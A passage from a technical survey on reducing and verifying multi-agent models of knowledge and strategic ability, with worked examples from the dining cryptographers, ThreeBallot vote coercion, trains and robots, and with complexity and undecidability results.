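The reduced model is smaller by a factor of only (*n* + 1)/2, and it still doubles in size with each added cryptographer. Fixing the payer does not reduce the 2ⁿ possible outcomes of the coin tosses, which account for most of the states. The experiment also kept every coin outcome for the case where the employer pays, although rotation makes many of these equivalent. Removing the duplicates would have nearly halved the reduced model but would not have changed its rate of growth.

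Symmetry saves much more in the muddy children puzzle. Each of *n* children sees the mud on the others' foreheads but not on her own, and their father repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if she is muddy. The children are interchangeable, so only the number of muddy children matters, and the 2ⁿ initial states reduce to *n* + 1. For 15 children, the checking time fell from 2,602 to 17 seconds. The memory used for BDDs fell only from 87 to 32 MB, because the changed evaluation of K creates additional BDDs.

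Data values can be interchangeable too. In *A data symmetry reduction technique for temporal-epistemic logic*, Cohen, Dam and colleagues report exponential savings in time and memory when verifying security properties. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) verify some systems of identical agents for any number of agents at once.

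### Knowledge and the order of events

Partial-order reduction also deletes states, so it can create false knowledge. In the five-state train model, train 1 is away in only one state, and the tunnel is empty in that state. Train 1 would therefore know, whenever it is away, that train 2 is not in the tunnel. In the full model it cannot know this, because train 2 may enter the tunnel while train 1 is away.

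Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu prevented this with one more condition on the search, which Penczek (2019) sets out in *Partial Order Reductions for Temporal, Epistemic, and Strategy Logics*. Let *J* be the set of agents whose knowledge the formula mentions. Whenever the search leaves out a possible event, the events it does explore must not change the local state of any agent in *J*. Together with C1 to C3, this condition preserves LTL with knowledge but without X, in both directions. CTL* with knowledge also needs the earlier single-event condition. Concurrency-fairness again makes C2 unnecessary, but the condition on *J* is still needed.

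If the formula concerns the knowledge of train 1, the search also finds the state in which train 1 is away and train 2 is in the tunnel. This gives the same seven-state model as for a coalition that contains train 1. With more trains, the reduction is large because the other trains can still return in a fixed order. For ten trains, the size formula by Lomuscio and colleagues gives 39 states instead of 6,144.

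If *J* contains every agent, the model is not reduced at all, because any event that changes the global state changes some agent's local state. A formula about what each cryptographer knows would prevent any reduction in this way, so a verifier would do better to check one cryptographer and rely on symmetry for the rest.

### A third party instead of coins

The largest reduction in the cryptographers' model comes from removing the coins. *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) replaces them with a trusted third party. Each cryptographer privately tells the third party whether he is paying, and the third party announces only whether the number of payers is odd. A model of one dinner then needs *n* + 1 initial states, one for each possible payer, instead of (*n* + 1) · 2ⁿ. With three cryptographers, the model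 has four initial states instead of 32.

They prove that the two models are bisimilar in a sense suited to knowledge. Paired states agree on the relevant facts. If an agent cannot distinguish state s from state t in one model, then in the other model it cannot distinguish the state paired with s from some state paired with t. Formulas built from K, including nested ones such as "1 knows that 2 knows", therefore have the same truth value in both models, provided they do not mention the coins or the individual announcements, which the smaller model lacks.

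The harder part of the proof is showing that the announcements reveal no more than the third party would. For two situations with the same number of payers but different people paying, the proof requires a coin outcome that produces the same announcements in both and leaves the coins the observer sees unchanged. In the dinner above, turning over the hidden coin does this. With more cryptographers, the solution is to turn over every coin on a chain that links the two possible payers and bypasses the observer.

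The published theorem omits the condition that such a chain must exist. Suppose cryptographers 1 and 3 each share a coin with 2 but not with each other. Then 2 sees every coin and can identify the payer, whereas a third party would tell him only that one of the others is paying. The statement "2 does not know that 1 paid" would therefore be true in the reduced model but false in the full one. Chaum gives the right condition, which is that shared coins must still connect the remaining participants after any one is removed. A ring of coins satisfies this condition.

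Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden tested the reduction on a broadcast system that Chaum built from repeated rounds of the protocol. The *n* agents can reserve slots anonymously in the first *n* rounds and send one bit each in the next *n*. The anonymity property needed an exception that allows an agent to learn what each of the others sent if they all sent the same bit. The model checker MCK took the following times to verify the property.

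| Agents | Rounds | Seconds, with coins | Seconds, with third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7,400 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | out of memory | 252 |
| 5 | 10 | out of memory | 1,998 |

For three agents the check became about 400 times faster, but the limit rose only from three agents to five.

The additional cases helped Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden work out when an agent can be sure that nobody else has reserved its slot. A reservation round shows 1 if an odd number of agents want the slot, so three agents can clash without noticing. Suppose four agents reserve among four slots and three of the slots show 1. At least three agents made those reservations, and if the fourth had chosen one of the same slots, that slot would show 0. Everyone therefore knows there is no clash. The checker confirmed a complete list of such cases for three, four and five agents, and they conjecture that the list is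 correct for any number.

Recent work still deals with small systems. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, used MCK on protocols that let agents agree on a value even if some of them fail. They checked whether agents decide as soon as they know enough, and found published protocols in which the agents could decide earlier. They describe the method as feasible "at least on small scale models".

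A compact representation does not remove the difficulty, because a checker evaluating K may still have to go through every combination of the variables that the agent cannot see. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) prove that checking knowledge formulas on models stored as BDDs is PSPACE-complete, even when the formulas have no temporal operators. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

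### Colluders and biased coins

The formula for cryptographer 1 covers only what he can work out alone. In a ring of four or more, the payer's two neighbours together know both of his coins, so if they pool what they know, they can tell that he reversed his announcement. Chaum's remedy is for every pair of participants to share a coin. Colluders then learn only whether somebody outside their group is paying, which identifies the payer only if one person is outside it.

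K also doesn't measure how likely each possibility is. Suppose the coin between 2 and 3 lands heads 99% of the time. After the announcements same, same, different, cryptographer 1 still considers both states possible, so ¬K₁ *paid₃* remains true. But if he initially thought 2 and 3 were equally likely to be paying, he can now be 99% sure that it is 3. This problem cannot be detected in the third-party model, because that model contains no coins.

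Chaum proved that if the coins are fair and independent, the announcements reveal whether the number of payers is odd and otherwise leave the observer's probabilities unchanged. Stating this in a formula requires a language that can express probabilities. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) adds an operator for "the probability of φ is at most *s*", measured relative to what an adversary cannot distinguish. The logic in *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) can also express how likely an agent is to know something. To preserve such formulas, a reduction has to keep the probabilities of the states an agent considers possible, so a verifier may replace the coins with a third party only after establishing that the coins are fair.

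## Vote coercion and what agents can bring about

The dining cryptographers only watch and draw conclusions. A coercer also acts, for example by demanding a receipt or threatening punishment, and voters can react to him. Whether he can learn or dictate a vote therefore depends on his strategic ability, meaning whether he has a strategy that succeeds whatever the voters do. A reduction that is safe for "all runs" properties can wrongly show that he has such a strategy or that he lacks one, because an added step may help either him or the voters.

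### Three ballots and one receipt

Rivest (2006), in *The ThreeBallot Voting System*, proposed a paper scheme in which voters can check that officials counted their votes but cannot prove to anyone how they voted. Each voter fills in three ballots that are identical except for their ID numbers. She marks the candidate she votes for on exactly two of the ballots and every other candidate on exactly one. A vote for Bob might look like this:

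| Candidate | Ballot 1 | Ballot 2 | Ballot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | mark | – | – |
| Bob | – | mark | mark |

A machine checks the marks, and the voter secretly chooses one of the three ballots for it to copy as a receipt. She then casts all three. Officials later publish every ballot on a website, where she can look for the one that matches her receipt. Each voter gives every candidate one extra mark, so anyone can calculate the result by subtracting the number of voters from each candidate's total. An official who alters ballots risks discovery, because voters hold receipts for a third of them and he does not know which third.

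If the voter copies ballot 1, her receipt shows a mark for Ann and none for Bob, although she voted for Bob. She can produce any receipt a coercer demands by marking ballot 1 as he wants and using the other two ballots to give each candidate the right number of marks.

A coercer can get around this by dictating all three ballots and checking whether all three patterns appear on the website. Several readers pointed out this attack to Rivest, who wrote that it made ThreeBallot "much less attractive" than he had hoped. Rivest and Smith, in *Three Voting Protocols*, argue that the attack fails if voters greatly outnumber the possible patterns, because other voters will probably cast the same patterns anyway. Two candidates allow four patterns, but the 33 candidates in Congo's 2006 presidential election would have allowed about 8.6 billion.

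### What the modelled coercer can do

*Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities with an Application to the ThreeBallot Voting* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022) models the scheme for the model checker MCMAS. The model leaves out the receipts, the ballot IDs and the voters' check of the website. The attacker is one of the voters, and his only decision is whether to vote. He cannot demand a receipt or dictate patterns, so the three-pattern attack cannot occur in this model. Checking the model can only establish whether one voter can use his own ballots and the published ones to work out another's vote.

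Coercion resistance here means that the attacker has no strategy for learning how voter *i* voted. The formula for the attacker's ability is

⟨⟨*att*⟩⟩F((*pub* ∧ *vᵢ*) → "*att* knows *i*'s choice")

where *pub* means that the authority has published the ballots and *vᵢ* that voter *i* has voted. As printed, this formula is true from the start. Before publication *pub* is false, so the implication holds trivially, and F requires it to hold only once. Belardinelli and colleagues report that the formula came out false in their larger tests, so the one they checked probably differed from the printed one. With G instead of F, it would express the intended claim, that whenever the ballots are public and *i* has voted, the attacker knows her choice.

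### Whose step is it?

Belardinelli and colleagues also give a smaller example. A voter chooses candidate 1 or 2 and may then secretly flip her vote through a separate channel. An election official, who sees neither step, publishes or suppresses the result. The voter can prevent candidate 1 from winning by voting for candidate 2 and not flipping her vote, but she cannot guarantee that candidate 1 wins, because the official may suppress the result.

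Suppose that a reduced model has one step too many.

- If the extra step lets the voter publish the result herself, she can make candidate 1 win. She cannot do this in the full model.
- If it lets the official swap the votes before publishing, she can no longer stop candidate 1. In the full model she can.

Both reduced models simulate the full one in the ordinary sense, because they contain all its runs. Ordinary simulation therefore preserves neither the truth nor the falsity of claims about ability. It requires only that a matching step exist, regardless of which agent chooses it.

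A safe reduction has to treat the group A and its opponents differently.

| Aim | Choices for the group A | Replies for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Prove ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ | only choices it certainly has | every reply they might have |
| Refute ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ | every choice it might have | only replies they certainly have |

A strategy that succeeds under the conditions in the first row also succeeds in the full model, because it uses only choices that the group has in the full model and succeeds against every reply available there. If no strategy succeeds under the conditions in the second row, none succeeds in the full model either, because the group has fewer choices there and faces more replies.

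The rules for runs are special cases of the first row. If A is empty, every agent is an opponent, and the row describes the over-approximation used to prove "all runs" properties. If A contains every agent, there are no opponents, and the row describes the under-approximation used to prove "some run" properties.

Alternating simulation turns the recipe into a relation between states. Suppose it pairs a state *s* in the full model with a state *s′* in the reduced model. Then for every choice the group has in *s′*, it must have a choice in *s* such that, whatever the others reply in *s*, some reply in *s′* leads to a state paired with the resulting one. The group can then copy a winning strategy from the reduced model move by move, provided it always knows which state it is in.

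### Strategies that use only what agents see

Suppose the official wants to publish the result exactly when candidate 1 has won. He sees neither the vote nor the flip, so he must either always publish or always suppress. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, gives the standard requirement, called uniformity, that an agent's strategy must choose the same action in any two states the agent cannot distinguish.

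The recipe therefore also needs a condition on information. To prove an ability, the reduced model must not let members of the group distinguish states that they cannot distinguish in the full model, and to refute one, it must let them distinguish all the states that they can distinguish there. Perfect information is the extreme case of the second rule. Every uniform strategy is also a strategy for agents who see everything, so if those agents cannot enforce γ, agents who see less cannot either.

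Definitions of ability also differ on whether the agents must know that their strategy works. Suppose that candidate 1 has won. If the official publishes the result, candidate 1 takes office, so the official can bring this about in an *objective* sense. But the official does not know who has won, and if it was candidate 2, publishing puts candidate 2 in office. He therefore lacks the ability in the *subjective* sense, which requires the strategy to work in every state he considers possible.

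The subjective reading makes a separate knowledge operator unnecessary, because "agent *i* knows φ" is equivalent to ⟨⟨*i*⟩⟩(φ U φ). The formula φ U φ is true if φ is true now, whatever the agent does, and the subjective reading requires φ to be true in every state that *i* considers possible. The coercion formula, which mentions knowledge, can therefore be written in ATL*.

### A bisimulation for groups with limited information

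Matching individual states is not enough under imperfect information. A verifier might match one state using the action *publish* and another using *suppress*, although the official cannot distinguish the two states and must take the same action in both. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore match strategies over whole sets of states. The *neighbourhood* of a state contains every state reachable from it by a chain of links, where each link joins two states that some member of A cannot distinguish. For a single agent, this is the set of states that the agent cannot distinguish from the original one.

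Their relation must satisfy four conditions.

1. Partners have the same labels.
2. If a member of A cannot distinguish *q′* from *r′*, and *q* is a partner of *q′*, then the same member cannot distinguish *q* from some partner of *r′*.
3. For each uniform choice of actions over a neighbourhood in one model, there is a uniform choice over the partner neighbourhood in the other. For any pair of partners in these neighbourhoods, every outcome of the second choice has a partner among the outcomes of the first.
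4. If two states have the same partner, they lie in the same neighbourhood.

If the conditions hold in both directions, the relation is a bisimulation for A. By the preservation theorem, related states then satisfy the same ATL* formulas in which A is the only group. The theorem assumes that agents choose actions based only on their current observation. It covers both the objective and subjective readings, and it allows nested operators and X. The theorem behind partial-order reduction for strategies excludes both nested operators and X.

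In the two-stage election, a verifier interested only in the official can merge states that lead to the same results. This reduces the model from nine states to six without changing the official's abilities.

In 2017 the group published an earlier version of the theorem, which lacked the fourth condition and was false. In one model of their counterexample, an agent reaches the same pair of indistinguishable states twice and would have to play *a* the first time and *b* the second, which it cannot do without memory. The other model has a separate copy of these states for each visit, and the agent succeeds because it can tell the copies apart. The old conditions accepted the two models as equivalent, although the second in effect gave the agent a bit of memory.

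The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since some models satisfy the same formulas without being bisimilar in this sense. The user has to propose both the smaller model and the relation, because the theorem doesn't produce them. Belardinelli and colleagues proved by hand that their relation meets the conditions. The STV tool can check a relation that the user supplies, and Kurpiewski and colleagues say this check takes polynomial time. The polynomial bound is clear for a single agent, who has just one action to choose in each neighbourhood. For larger groups, the number of joint choices can be exponential, and the bound that Belardinelli and colleagues prove is much higher.

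### From ballots to totals

The full ThreeBallot model contains every way of placing the marks. With two candidates, there are nine ways to vote for Bob, because the voter has three choices for the ballot without Bob's mark and three for the ballot with Ann's. Belardinelli and colleagues reduced this model in two steps. First, the voting machine sorts each voter's three ballots, which leaves two of the nine arrangements, one with Ann's mark on the same ballot as one of Bob's and one with it on a separate ballot. Second, the authority publishes each candidate's total number of marks instead of the ballots.

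| Voters, candidates | States, full model | States, sorted ballots | States, totals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 5.9 million | 290,000 | 6,300 |
| 2, 3 | 330 million | 11 million | 170,000 |
| 2, 4 | 8.8 billion | timed out | 4.6 million |
| 3, 2 | 29 billion | 310 million | 93,000 |
| 4, 2 | 170 trillion | 390 billion | 7.8 million |

For two voters and two candidates, the model shrinks about 940-fold, and for four voters about 22 million-fold. Computation shrinks less regularly because MCMAS stores states in BDDs. With two voters and two candidates, the reported BDD size fell only from 14 million to 10 million. With three candidates, the sorted model had 30 times fewer states than the full model but took 29 seconds to check instead of 13. Belardinelli and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra constraints on the sorted ballots, which probably made the BDDs larger.

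Under imperfect information, MCMAS crashed on the full and sorted models with three or four voters, so the table's results for those sizes come from runs with perfect information. Such runs can refute the attacker's ability but not prove it. On the model with only totals, MCMAS handled nine voters and two candidates in 140 seconds under imperfect information. But its options for uniform strategies were unstable and some experiments gave inconsistent results, so the reduction is better supported than the individual verdicts.

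The proof for the second reduction also has a gap. In the larger models, voters can watch the website while the authority copies the ballots onto it. Suppose only two ballots have appeared, both from one voter other than the attacker, one blank and one with a mark for Bob alone. Her third ballot must carry both marks, since Ann needs one and the voter must have voted for somebody. The attacker therefore knows that she chose Bob. In the model with totals, he sees at most "Ann 0, Bob 1", which also fits a first ballot from somebody who voted for Ann. The proposed relation pairs these two states, but a formula about the attacker's knowledge is true in only one of them.

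The coercion property is still safe, because it concerns only what the attacker knows after publication. If two other voters chose different candidates, exchanging all their ballots leaves the website unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell who chose whom. If all the others chose the same candidate, the attacker can already work that out from the totals. So after publication, he learns no more about any one voter from the complete ballots than from the totals.

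### When the answer is "unknown"

A bisimulation gives a definite answer but restricts which states can be merged. Three-valued abstraction permits coarser models, though it can leave some questions undecided. *Abstractions of Multi-Agent Systems* used a third truth value for knowledge, and *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) uses one for Strategy Logic, an extension of ATL* whose formulas can refer to individual strategies.

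The reduced model has two sets of actions for each agent and two sets of steps. *Must* actions and steps form a lower bound on what can happen, and *may* actions and steps form an upper bound. Basic facts can be undefined too, for instance if they hold in only some of the merged states. Following the recipe above, a checker can then evaluate ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ twice:

- It is true if the group succeeds with must actions against all may steps.
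- It is false if the group fails even with may actions when only must steps count against it.
- Otherwise it is undefined.

Suppose a verifier of the two-stage election merges all states in which the official is about to act into a single state, *Cast*. Publishing in *Cast* may lead to a win for either candidate, depending on the full state, so neither outcome is a must step. The official can suppress the result in all the merged states.

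| Claim at the start | Answer in the merged model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The official can make some candidate win | true | publishing always produces a winner |
| The voter can make candidate 1 win | false | the official can certainly suppress the result |
| The official can make candidate 1 win | undefined | publishing may or may not elect candidate 1 |

The third claim is false in the full model because the voter can choose candidate 2. Splitting Cast according to who is ahead lets the checker detect this. Even without the split, the checker never gives a wrong answer, and an "undefined" result shows where more detail could help. With a one-way abstraction, the user must decide beforehand whether to try to prove or refute the claim.

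Bounds can also apply to the formula instead of the model. STV's fixpoint approximation checks one condition that implies the ability and another that the ability implies, both easier to decide than the ability itself. The ability exists if the first condition is true and doesn't exist if the second is false. Otherwise the approximation is inconclusive.

### Replacing an agent's surroundings

Most of a large model usually describes agents other than those whose abilities are in question. Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces these surroundings with a small module, the *assumption*, that describes only what the agent needs to know about them. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, adapted this older technique to agents with imperfect information, and *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* develops it further. The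 basic rule has two premises for each member *i* of the group:

1. Agent *i*, combined with its assumption, has a strategy for its own goal ψᵢ.
2. The agents around *i* satisfy the assumption. Every run of theirs matches a run that the assumption accepts, once irrelevant variables and repeated states are ignored.

It follows that the group has a joint strategy in the full system that achieves all the goals ψᵢ at once. The second premise can be limited to agents within a fixed number of connections of *i*, where two agents are connected if one reads a variable that the other controls. If these nearby agents already satisfy the assumption, adding more distant ones cannot violate it.

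The rule follows the recipe for proving abilities. The assumption allows at least everything the surroundings can do, so a strategy that succeeds against the assumption also succeeds against the surroundings. The agent can use the same strategy in the full system because the strategy depends only on the agent's local states. This also holds if the agent remembers its past local states, so the rule covers agents with memory.

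Mikulski and colleagues tested the rule on voters who may show their votes to a coercer, who may then punish them. The researchers checked the formula that voter 1 can ensure that she is never punished unless she votes for candidate 1. She can do this by voting for candidate 1, so the result is little evidence of her freedom to vote, but the formula is still useful for comparing the methods. They assumed a simplified coercer who waits only for voter 1's report. The times are for fixpoint approximation.

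| Voters | States, full model | Seconds | States, with assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 | 161 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 12,200 | 0.8 | 1,127 | under 0.1 |
| 4 | 279,000 | 30 | 7,889 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6,430,000 | timed out | 55,200 | 8 |
| 6 | timed out | – | 386,000 | 135 |
| 7 | timed out | – | timed out | – |

The limit rose from four voters to six. The state counts match 23ⁿ for the full model and 23 · 7ⁿ⁻¹ for the model with the assumption, so each additional voter still multiplies the size of the smaller model by seven. The smaller model apparently still describes the other voters, although they do not matter to the formula being checked. An assumption that only described how the coercer may treat voter 1 would not need to grow with the number of voters.

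### Robots that share a task

*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* reports experiments with robots that carry packages through a factory. The first goal was to verify that the robots can together keep all their energy levels above zero until one of them delivers a package. The researchers guessed that robot 1 could deliver a package alone, so they checked that it can and that each other robot can keep its own energy above zero. These separate abilities imply the joint one as long as a robot without energy cannot deliver anything.

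| Robots, locations, initial energy | States, full model | Approximation | States, with assumptions | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | inconclusive, 0.6 s | 1,356 | yes, under 0.01 s |
| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | inconclusive, 13 s | 9,116 | yes, 0.5 s |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timed out | 27,000 | yes, 3 s |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | 440,000 | yes, 58 s |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | 520,000 | timed out |

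The method lets the tool handle only one more robot, but it also turns inconclusive answers into definite ones. Fixpoint approximation works well for single agents and poorly for groups, and the rule replaces one question about a group with several about single agents.

These experiments used an extended version of STV. The 2021 version could already load a user's own system of asynchronous agents and look for strategies without recall, by approximation or direct search. In the voting and robot experiments, the largest models for which STV reached an answer had about 580,000 states, because it stores each state individually. MCMAS, which uses BDDs, checked a ThreeBallot model with 260 trillion states.

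### Goals that depend on each other

The basic rule fails when one agent can reach its goal only with another's cooperation. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* demonstrates this with a variant of the trains in which the green light is always for one particular train. The controller may give it to any train that is waiting. Two trains want to pass through the tunnel again and again, which in the notation of the earlier example is

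⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩(G F *in₁* ∧ G F *in₂*).

The trains can achieve this by taking turns. After leaving the tunnel, each train returns to the waiting point only once the light is green for the other, so the controller never has to choose between the same two waiting trains twice.

To apply the rule, a verifier would have to prove that train 1 can ensure G F *in₁* by itself. But if train 2 keeps returning at once, the controller may give it the green light every time, and train 1 waits forever. A stronger assumption that rules this out would not help, because train 2 and the controller do not satisfy it. The assumption would have to describe the strategy train 2 follows, but the second premise covers everything train 2 can do.

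A slightly different goal, that the light turns green for each train again and again, can be split between the trains. Train 2 can ensure that the light keeps turning green for train 1 by staying away until it does, and train 1 can do the same for train 2. The original goal cannot be split this way, because the rule allows each agent's goal to mention only variables in that agent's own part of the model, and train 1's position is not in train 2's part.

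A more general rule lets the verifier divide the group into subgroups and prove what each subgroup can achieve together. In the second robot experiment, some robots could not reach the storage area alone, so the researchers checked them in pairs. The full model with four robots ran out of memory, while the direct search solved the problem for six robots in 0.36 seconds. The approximation remained inconclusive because each check still involved a group of two.

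The general rule is complete, meaning it can prove every true claim of this form, but only because the verifier may put the whole group into one subgroup and use all the remaining agents as the assumption, which is the original problem again. How much the method saves therefore depends on how independent the agents' goals are. The verifier also has to find both the division and the assumptions by hand.

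## How hard verification remains in the worst case

Most of the reductions so far let a checker handle only two or three more agents, but a few systems, such as the trains, shrank from exponential to linear size. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory any algorithm needs to solve them, explains why no reduction can do this well on every system. The limit is stricter for agents with perfect recall, because no algorithm can decide every case.

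### Measuring cost against the description

The results below use the following classes, each of which contains all those listed above it. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input length, and "exponential" means bounded by two raised to a polynomial in that length.

| Class | Problems that a program can solve |
|---|---|
| P | in polynomial time |
| NP | in polynomial time, if it may guess a solution and only has to check it |
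| Δ₂ᴾ | in polynomial time, if it may put questions to a solver for NP problems |
| PSPACE | with a polynomial amount of memory |
| EXP | in exponential time |
| NEXP | in exponential time, if it may guess an exponentially long solution and only has to check it |
| P^NEXP | in polynomial time, if it may put questions to a solver for NEXP problems |
| AEXP(poly) | in exponential time, if two opposing players take polynomially many turns at guessing |
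| 2EXP | in doubly exponential time |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

The complexity of verification depends on whether the input is the model or the system description. A checker that visits every state once takes time proportional to the size of the model. Because of state explosion, the same checker takes time exponential in the size of the description, which is what the user supplies. Even for agents with perfect information, checking ATL takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge showed in 2006 that it is EXP-complete for descriptions in a compact modelling language.

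It is also useful to measure the complexity of verification relative to the size of the model, because partial-order reduction shrinks the model but leaves the system's description unchanged. As Jamroga and colleagues point out, this measure indicates how much computation a reduction can save.

### Strategies longer than the system

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) determines the computational complexity of verification for agents with imperfect information and no recall. Its succinct system descriptions represent states with yes/no variables and possible steps with logical formulas. The input languages of MCMAS and MCK translate naturally into this form.

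| What the formula may express | Cost in the size of the model | Cost in the size of a succinct description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Epistemic strategy logic | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| One-step abilities, objective | P | PSPACE |
| One-step abilities, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP |

In ATL, each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applies to a single temporal operator, while in ATL* it can apply to any combination of temporal operators. Epistemic strategy logic refers to individual strategies, as Strategy Logic does, and adds operators for knowledge. Each problem is complete for the class in the right-hand column.

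Verification gets harder mainly because strategies can be so long. A strategy without recall is a table with one action for each observation the agent can make, so it has no more rows than the model has states. A checker can guess the table, delete the steps that the strategy rules out and check what is left, so checking a single ATL ability is in NP. If the agent observes *m* yes/no variables, however, the table can have 2*ᵐ* rows. In a group of fourteen cryptographers, each observes 17 such variables (two coins, whether he is paying and fourteen announcements), so a strategy for one of them may need up to 131,072 rows. Guessing and checking such a table takes exponential time, so checking a single ability is in NEXP.

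There is no general shortcut, because such tables can encode logical puzzles that are NEXP-complete to decide. A puzzle asks whether there are Boolean functions *f₁*, …, *fₘ*, each depending on given variables among *y₁*, …, *yₙ*, that make a formula Φ true for all values of the *y*'s. In the corresponding system, opponents choose the values of the *y*'s. Agent *i* then sees only the values on which *fᵢ* depends, and answers yes or no. It must give the same answer whenever it sees the same values, so its strategy is a Boolean function of those values. The team can therefore always make Φ true exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

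ATL needs more than NEXP because its formulas can contain "cannot" and can place one ability inside another. Guessing a suitable strategy is enough to prove that a group has an ability, but proving that the group lacks one requires ruling out every strategy. The checker therefore works through the formula from the inside out and determines, for each ability and each state, whether a suitable strategy exists. Each round involves exponentially many of these checks, but the number of rounds is at most the length of the formula. Such a procedure still belongs to P^NEXP, as He and colleagues show.

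The proof of the matching lower bound uses a puzzle whose solution must be found one bit at a time, each depending on the earlier ones. The coalition announces the earlier bits, and an opponent may either test the current solution or challenge one of the announcements. Nested abilities in the formula settle the challenges.

In epistemic strategy logic, a formula can alternate between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". Checking such a formula amounts to playing a game in which each move may be an exponentially long table, so the problem's complexity is AEXP(poly).

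### A corrected classification

In 2015, Huang, Chen and Su classified ATL and ATL* over succinct descriptions as NEXP-complete. He et al. later found errors in both halves of the argument. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to help with their own proofs.

The earlier proof of NEXP-hardness used formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X *f*, which concern a single step. Under the objective reading, only the action in the current state matters for such a formula, so the group needs no long table and the problem is only PSPACE-complete. The proof's argument for the NEXP upper bound used a computation that switches polynomially often between the two players' guesses, which shows only that the problem is in AEXP(poly), a larger class.

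There is also a simpler reason to doubt the old result. Since ATL contains negation, a checker for "A can" must also decide "A cannot". If both were in NEXP, every NEXP problem would have checkable certificates for negative answers as well as positive ones, which few complexity theorists expect.

The subjective reading removes the advantage of one-step formulas. The strategy has to succeed in every state that some member of the group considers possible, and other members may observe different things in those states, so they again need a table. Checking a one-step formula then becomes as hard as checking full ATL*.

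### When the description lists local states

Jamroga and colleagues showed in 2020 that the complexity is much lower for networks of agents like the trains, where checking abilities that are not nested is PSPACE-complete in the size of the description.

The agents' descriptions list all their local states. A strategy picks one event per local state, so it is never longer than the description. The checker guesses a strategy, deletes the events the strategy rules out from the agents' descriptions, and checks an ordinary LTL property of the remaining system, all with polynomial memory. Checking LTL on such a network of agents is already PSPACE-complete, so determining what the controller can enforce is no harder, in worst-case complexity, than determining what happens on all runs.

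The two results are compatible because they measure complexity against different input sizes. Listing the cryptographer's local states turns 17 variables into up to 131,072 entries. This doesn't make him easier to verify, because memory that is polynomial in the number of entries may be exponential in the number of variables. The PSPACE bound is informative for agents with few local states, such as a train with three, while P^NEXP better describes the difficulty for voters or election authorities that store many variables.

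### Agents that remember everything

An agent without recall has finitely many strategies, and a checker could in principle try them all. An agent with perfect recall can act differently after each of infinitely many histories. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Țiplea, 2011) proves that no algorithm can decide ATL for such agents when they have imperfect information. The proof simulates Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that checking a formula would determine whether a given machine runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every machine.

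One way to build such a simulation is to have two agents in a coalition each output the machine's successive configurations, that is, its tape, head position and internal state. An opponent decides when each agent starts the next configuration, and neither agent sees what the other has to do. If both agents output the same configuration together, their symbols must match. If one agent is a configuration ahead, its configuration must follow from the other's by one step of the machine. A referee with finitely many states can check either case, because one step changes the tape only near the head.

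Neither agent knows which check is being run, so they can always pass only by reciting the machine's true computation. When the agents must also never recite a halting configuration, they have a strategy if and only if the machine runs forever.

The trick depends on what the agents cannot see. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem becomes decidable for some classes of systems, such as those with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below it. One of the two witnesses would then see everything the other sees, so the opponent could no longer hide each witness's instructions from the other.

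### What still works for agents with memory

Partial-order reduction also works for agents with memory. Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues prove this in *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall* (2024) for formulas without X or nested abilities. The reduction produces a smaller model, but checking that model is still an undecidable problem.

They also give a method for proving some abilities. It adds to an agent's local state everything the agent could deduce about the current global state and then looks for a strategy without recall.

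The planner with the extra event *wait* sees only its own state, so it needed recall to deliver a plan without ever having another one ready while the enactor was busy. At the start, the planner knows that the system is in (idle, free). After it computes a plan and hands it over, it is idle again but considers both (idle, busy) and (idle, free) possible, because the enactor may or may not have finished. The construction gives the planner one local state for being idle at the start and another for being idle after the handover, so a strategy without recall can achieve the goal by computing in the first and waiting in the second.

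If a strategy without recall succeeds in the expanded system, then a strategy with finite memory succeeds in the original one, so positive results are reliable. A negative result is less reliable because the expanded system can miss strategies that need recall. Suppose a robot has to visit a room to the left of a junction and a room to the right, and returns to the junction after each visit. With recall, it can go left first and then right. But the robot knows exactly where it is both times it chooses, so the construction does not separate the two situations, and a strategy without recall always picks the same direction.

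The expanded system can be exponentially larger than the original, because its local states are sets of global states. Gurov and colleagues report no experiments, and they knew of no implemented checker for agents with imperfect information and perfect recall.

### What the bounds imply for reductions

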